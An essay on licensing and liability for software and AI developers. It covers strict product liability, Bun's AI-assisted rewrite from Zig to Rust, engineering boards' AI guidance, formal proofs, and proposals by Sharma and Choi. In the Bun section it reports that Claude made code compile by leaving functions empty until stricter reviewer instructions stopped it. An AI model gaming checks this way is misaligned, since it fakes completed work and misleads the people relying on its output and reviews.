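| What the victim proves | Lack of reasonable care | Departure from the profession's standard | A defect, sometimes with the help of a presumption |
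| Can the contract limit it? | Often | Usually not | No |
| Purely financial loss to a business | Usually not covered | Covered for clients | Not covered |

Strict liability probably makes individual licences less necessary for products. The victim does not have to find out which developer made the mistake or whether that developer was competent, and the company has a reason to check its staff's work. American states exempted manufacturers' engineers from licensing partly on the ground that the company was already responsible for the product.

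The directive also does not reward a company for employing licensed people, as none of its exemptions mentions staff qualifications. In a negligence case, a company might point to its chartered engineers as evidence of care, but a court applying strict liability has no reason to consider their qualifications. Reed Smith advises companies to prepare for the directive by mapping where they are exposed, organising their evidence, reviewing supplier contracts, checking how they handle updates, and reconsidering their insurance, but it does not suggest hiring people with particular credentials.

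Insurers could still create demand for licences by charging licensed developers lower premiums, a possibility Vint Cerf raised in 2013. The directive should make this more pressing, since the law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the directive now covers software. But insurers will offer a discount only if they have evidence that licensed developers cause fewer claims, and nobody has produced any. They can more easily ask for things they can check, such as test records and prompt security updates.

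The case for a licence is stronger where a client depends on a developer's judgement and the directive does not apply, as with the town and its billing program. A professional standard would let the town recover its money. A licence would be one way to persuade American courts to apply that standard, though under Choi's argument they would apply it without one.

Liability also applies only after the harm, and it falls on the company, so it cannot stop a careless person from practising, as Missouri's board did after the Hyatt Regency collapse. Choi describes how Boeing gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more power late in the design and failed to tell regulators or pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing already knew it would have to pay for a crash. A licensed engineer whose signature the design needed could have refused to sign, but she would have been defying her own employer,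 and the American exemption for manufacturers means no state required her signature.

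## Code written by AI, and proposals to license the people who build AI

An engineer can refuse to sign a bad design only if she understands it. Understanding software is getting harder, because one developer using AI can now produce more code in two weeks than she could read in a year.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the Zig version had 535,496 lines, the translation took eleven days, and he was the only engineer. Up to 64 copies of Claude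 worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source. But Simon Willison (2026), an outside programmer, searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool that July and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. The new version was already running on many computers.

Over the eleven days, the AI wrote about 48,700 lines a day. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. That is roughly 700 lines per engineer per working day, so the AI was nearly seventy times as fast as one engineer. His estimate may be too low. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite by hand takes about eighteen months with luck, and sometimes more than two years, because the old program keeps changing in the meantime.

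Reading the code is a bigger problem than writing it. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all as they arrived, Sumner would have had to get through about one line a second, day and night. Even at 500 lines an hour, or one every seven seconds, he would have needed about 250 eight-hour days. He read a lot of the code beside the original, but he relied mainly on other checks:

- Bun already had about 60,000 tests, containing up to 1.4 million individual checks. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the Rust version.
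- The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked through them.
- Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
- When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point Claude was getting code to compile by leaving functions empty. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the problem stopped.

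On the whole this worked. Sumner counts 19 new faults, all since fixed, against 128 old bugs that the new version removes. But some of the 19 show what these checks can miss. In one, Claude copied a line almost exactly, but Rust drops that kind of line from the version users receive, so a necessary step was lost. A reader comparing the two lines could easily have missed the fault. In another, Claude left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a reduction nobody had approved, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

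A translation is also the easiest case for this method, because the old program already defines the right answer. Someone building a new program has to work out the right answer and write the tests as well.

### Could an engineer have sealed it?

Nobody needs a licence to work on Bun. But if an engineer used the same method to produce control software for a city's water supply, and the state required her seal, she could seal it only if she had been in responsible charge of the work.

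Most engineering bodies that have addressed AI have restated existing duties. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, reminded its members in *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that their ethical and professional obligations still apply. NCEES, the council of American licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that makes licensed engineers responsible for the output of any AI they use. They must check it independently before using it, and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licence holders in January 2026 because engineers across the country were using AI to generate plans, according to its *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board had not made the statement a rule.

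Sumner's method might satisfy the NCEES statement. Tests that existed before the translation are a fairly independent check. The AI reviewers are less independent, because they were copies of the model that wrote the code and may miss the same errors. Leveson raised the same doubt about N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, because the teams tend to make similar mistakes.

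The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) has gone further. Its AI guidelines require engineers to verify all the data they give an AI, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Sumner knew how to do the work, since he had written the first version of Bun himself in a year without AI, but he estimated that doing it without AI would have taken three people a year. An expert can meet the requirement if "capable" means knowing how to do the work, but if it means being able to do it in practice, no engineer can seal anything large that an AI wrote. The board probably had calculations and site plans in mind, which one person can redo.

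The National Society of Professional Engineers considers an invented case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer uses AI to draft a report and to design changes to a groundwater system. She checks the report's facts against journal articles, and the society's ethics board accepts that review as thorough. However, it faults her for putting the client's confidential data into a public tool and for leaving out citations. She only glances over the designs, and the client finds that some dimensions don't line up and that safety features required by local regulations are missing. The board concludes that she was not in responsible charge of the designs and acted unethically by sealing them.

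The society requires an engineer in responsible charge to take part from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them does not count, so better checking at the end would not have been enough. The ethics board compares AI to an intern. The engineer sets the constraints, challenges the answers and makes sure she understands them.

Sumner was closely involved in the work. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the program's structure, spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert common patterns, tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448, and monitored it for most of the eleven days. His understanding of the result was weaker, as the file-name limit shows. The head of a large human design team also misses things, but her staff cannot produce work fifty or a hundred times faster than she can read it.

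An engineer in that position could honestly take responsibility for the method, meaning which tests the program had to pass and what happened when it failed. North Carolina's board and the NSPE ask for more than that.

### Proving things about the program

Regulators could instead certify the program, as inspectors certify a boiler under the ASME code, and put less weight on who wrote it. Tests alone are weak grounds for a certificate because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try, while a machine-checked proof can cover every case.

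Such a proof starts with a *specification*, an exact statement in a formal language of what the program must do. A person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the *proof checker*, rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the ones before. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, which makes the method attractive for code written by AI. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) makes this case and lists the CompCert compiler (2005) among the early successes.

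The town's water-billing program shows both the strength of a proof and its main weakness. Its meters have five digits, so there are 10 billion possible pairs of old and new readings. No tester would try them all, but a proof can cover them. Suppose the specification says that usage is the new reading minus the old one, or zero if the new reading is lower. One household's meter goes from 99,950 past 99,999 and round to 30. It has used 80 units, the program bills it for none, and the proof is perfectly valid. The specification should have been

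*usage* = (*new* − *old*) mod 100,000

where "mod 100,000" means adding 100,000 if the answer is negative. That gives 80. The proof checker could not have found the mistake, because the program did exactly what the town had specified.

A proof also covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. If a developer proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the program could still crash that way on longer inputs, or give the wrong answer, such as letting in a user with the wrong password.

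Until recently, proving a program correct was rarely worth the effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But according to Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, automatic verification becomes necessary once AI produces more code than people can review.

Theorem Labs, a company that builds verification tools, reports translating work from one proof language to another about 350 times faster than people could verify it by hand. People define once how to generate specifications for this kind of task, and each translated item then gets its own specification automatically. As with Bun's tests, this works because the original defines what counts as correct. A new hospital records system would have no original, so somebody would have to decide what it should do.

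Other obstacles, according to Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, include missing tools, cost, and organisations that don't adopt verified code even when it exists. AI should reduce the cost, but very large projects and organisational inertia may delay adoption for some time.

If proofs become routine, it might make most sense to license the person who approves the specification and states what the proof leaves out. A specification can be much shorter than the code, so that person could read all of it before signing, as a bridge engineer reads a drawing. They would still need practical knowledge of what the software measures or controls, such as the fact that water meters go back to zero after reaching their highest reading.

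### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Boards that regulate sealed work are concerned with people who use AI, but Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to license the people who build it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she blames harmful AI on engineers who either do not know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to.

Her main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict how they would fare. Some went from design to use in hospitals within four weeks. Researchers reviewed 731 such tools and found only five that predicted adequately in sound studies. Another group reviewed 62 and judged none fit for clinical use. The developers had made basic errors in training and testing them.

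Her scheme follows medicine:

1. Universities would teach a common curriculum, with compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now include.
2. Congress would create a federal licensing board that included members of the public as well as practitioners.
3. The board would define AI engineering. Sharma would include training a model, but leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model should count. Academic research and open-source work would need no licence.
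4. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Her model is the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, which took thousands of experts six years.
5. The board would investigate complaints, and could fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licences.
6. People harmed by bad work could sue the engineer for malpractice, and insurers would presumably sell cover.

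She accepts that this could take years. She also hopes the licence would give engineers a reason to resist their employers, since an engineer who could lose her livelihood would hesitate to sell a badly tested tool to a hospital.

The research exemption looks like the weakest part. Decisions about how to train a model largely determine how it behaves, and companies make many of them in research laboratories long before a product exists. A company could call that stage research and need licenses only for the small team that prepares the release.

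### Choi's strict liability, for now

Bryan Choi wants courts to treat ordinary software developers as professionals, but he does not extend this to people who build AI. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) applies the same three conditions to AI developers. He thinks AI meets the condition that bad outcomes are unavoidable, but has doubts about the other two.

Members of a profession must make judgements that outsiders cannot easily second-guess. Choi finds that AI developers make most of theirs early on, when they choose a learning method, its settings and the training data, and that even then they often reuse other people's choices. He expects experts to agree on good practice sooner than they have in conventional software. A profession must also provide something society cannot do without, and in his view AI was not yet essential. If heavy liability led companies to offer less AI, the loss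 would matter less than a shortage of doctors.

He therefore favours strict liability for AI in the short term. On the legal site Jotwell, a reviewer of his article agrees. Later, as AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply ordinary negligence where experts agree on baseline standards, and the malpractice standard where they still rely on judgement.

Choi's view that AI was not essential has probably become outdated faster than the rest of his argument. In May 2026 PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, described AI tools as already part of its members' practice in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). If courts followed Choi's theory, the rules for AI companies would become more lenient as people came to depend more on their products, which would be hard to justify to the public.

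### Objections to licensing individuals

Sharma and Choi disagree most about what the lack of agreed standards implies. Choi sees it as a reason for courts to hold back from applying a professional standard, while Sharma sees it as the reason to create a profession, which would then have to agree on a standard. She points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and argues that even an incomplete minimum standard is useful.

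The history of engineering gives her limited support. American states licensed engineers for decades before they shared an examination, so a board can be set up before a common exam exists, but for much of that time clients could learn little from a licence. Where a profession already knows which errors are basic, as with the Covid tools, a board could start punishing them fairly soon. Nobody has a list of basic errors for a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use in different ways.

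Large teams make it hard to identify the person responsible. Sharma replies that malpractice law already divides liability within hospitals, and that compulsory records of design decisions would help victims trace a mistake. AI might weaken this objection. Sumner's port had one engineer, so it was clear who was in charge, though there was some doubt about how much one person could oversee.

Legislators may also be able to define the work more narrowly than Sharma does. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a 2018 essay, starts from tasks that the law already entrusts to professionals. According to its abstract in The Texas Lawbook, the essay predicts that as AI takes over these tasks, courts will come under pressure to look behind the AI for a responsible human. Legislators could then start with AI that replaces a doctor or an engineer, and would not have to define "AI engineering".

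American law currently relies on professionals staying involved. Since 2016, some medical software has been exempt from federal regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor can do that for one recommendation, but may stop when the software makes hundreds a day and is nearly always right.

Sharma proposes to solve the problem of borders with a federal licence, like those for pilots and nuclear reactor operators, which would spare developers from dealing with fifty state boards. It would do less about foreign companies because developers, unlike reactor operators, don't have to be on site. They can train a model anywhere and sell access to it over the internet. Congress could require a licensed American to approve each imported system, but she would be reviewing work she had no part in, which the NSPE does not accept as responsible charge.

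A licence could also protect established companies and their staff from competition. Sharma concedes that some licences are absurd, and notes that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She proposes a licensing board with equal numbers of practitioners and outsiders, and enough money to investigate complaints. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, would enforce the standards. In a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, the Supreme Court ruled that such boards can face antitrust claims unless the state clearly authorises and actively supervises what they do.

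She too quickly treats the general case against licensing as a collection of horror stories, since Kleiner and Soltas estimated substantial average losses from licensing across many American occupations. Her safeguards are sensible but designed for a profession of many independent practitioners. Many of the leading AI developers work for a few large companies, which could pay for training, records and insurance far more easily than a start-up could.

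### Support from engineers and in Congress

David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at a Californian technology group, mentioned Sharma's proposal at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Sharma thanks him in her article for his advice on it, so his support was not entirely independent.

The NSPE similarly wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same licensing standards as a Professional Engineer. It names energy, water, healthcare and transport among the critical areas. This group is narrower than Sharma's and is defined by the danger of the work instead of the technology. The NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would benefit if more work required a licence.

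Licensing the people who build AI would achieve less than it appears to if legislators copied the existing rules, including the industrial exemption. If states treated AI systems as products, the exemption would cover the staff of the companies that build them, and the licence would apply mainly to outside consultants.
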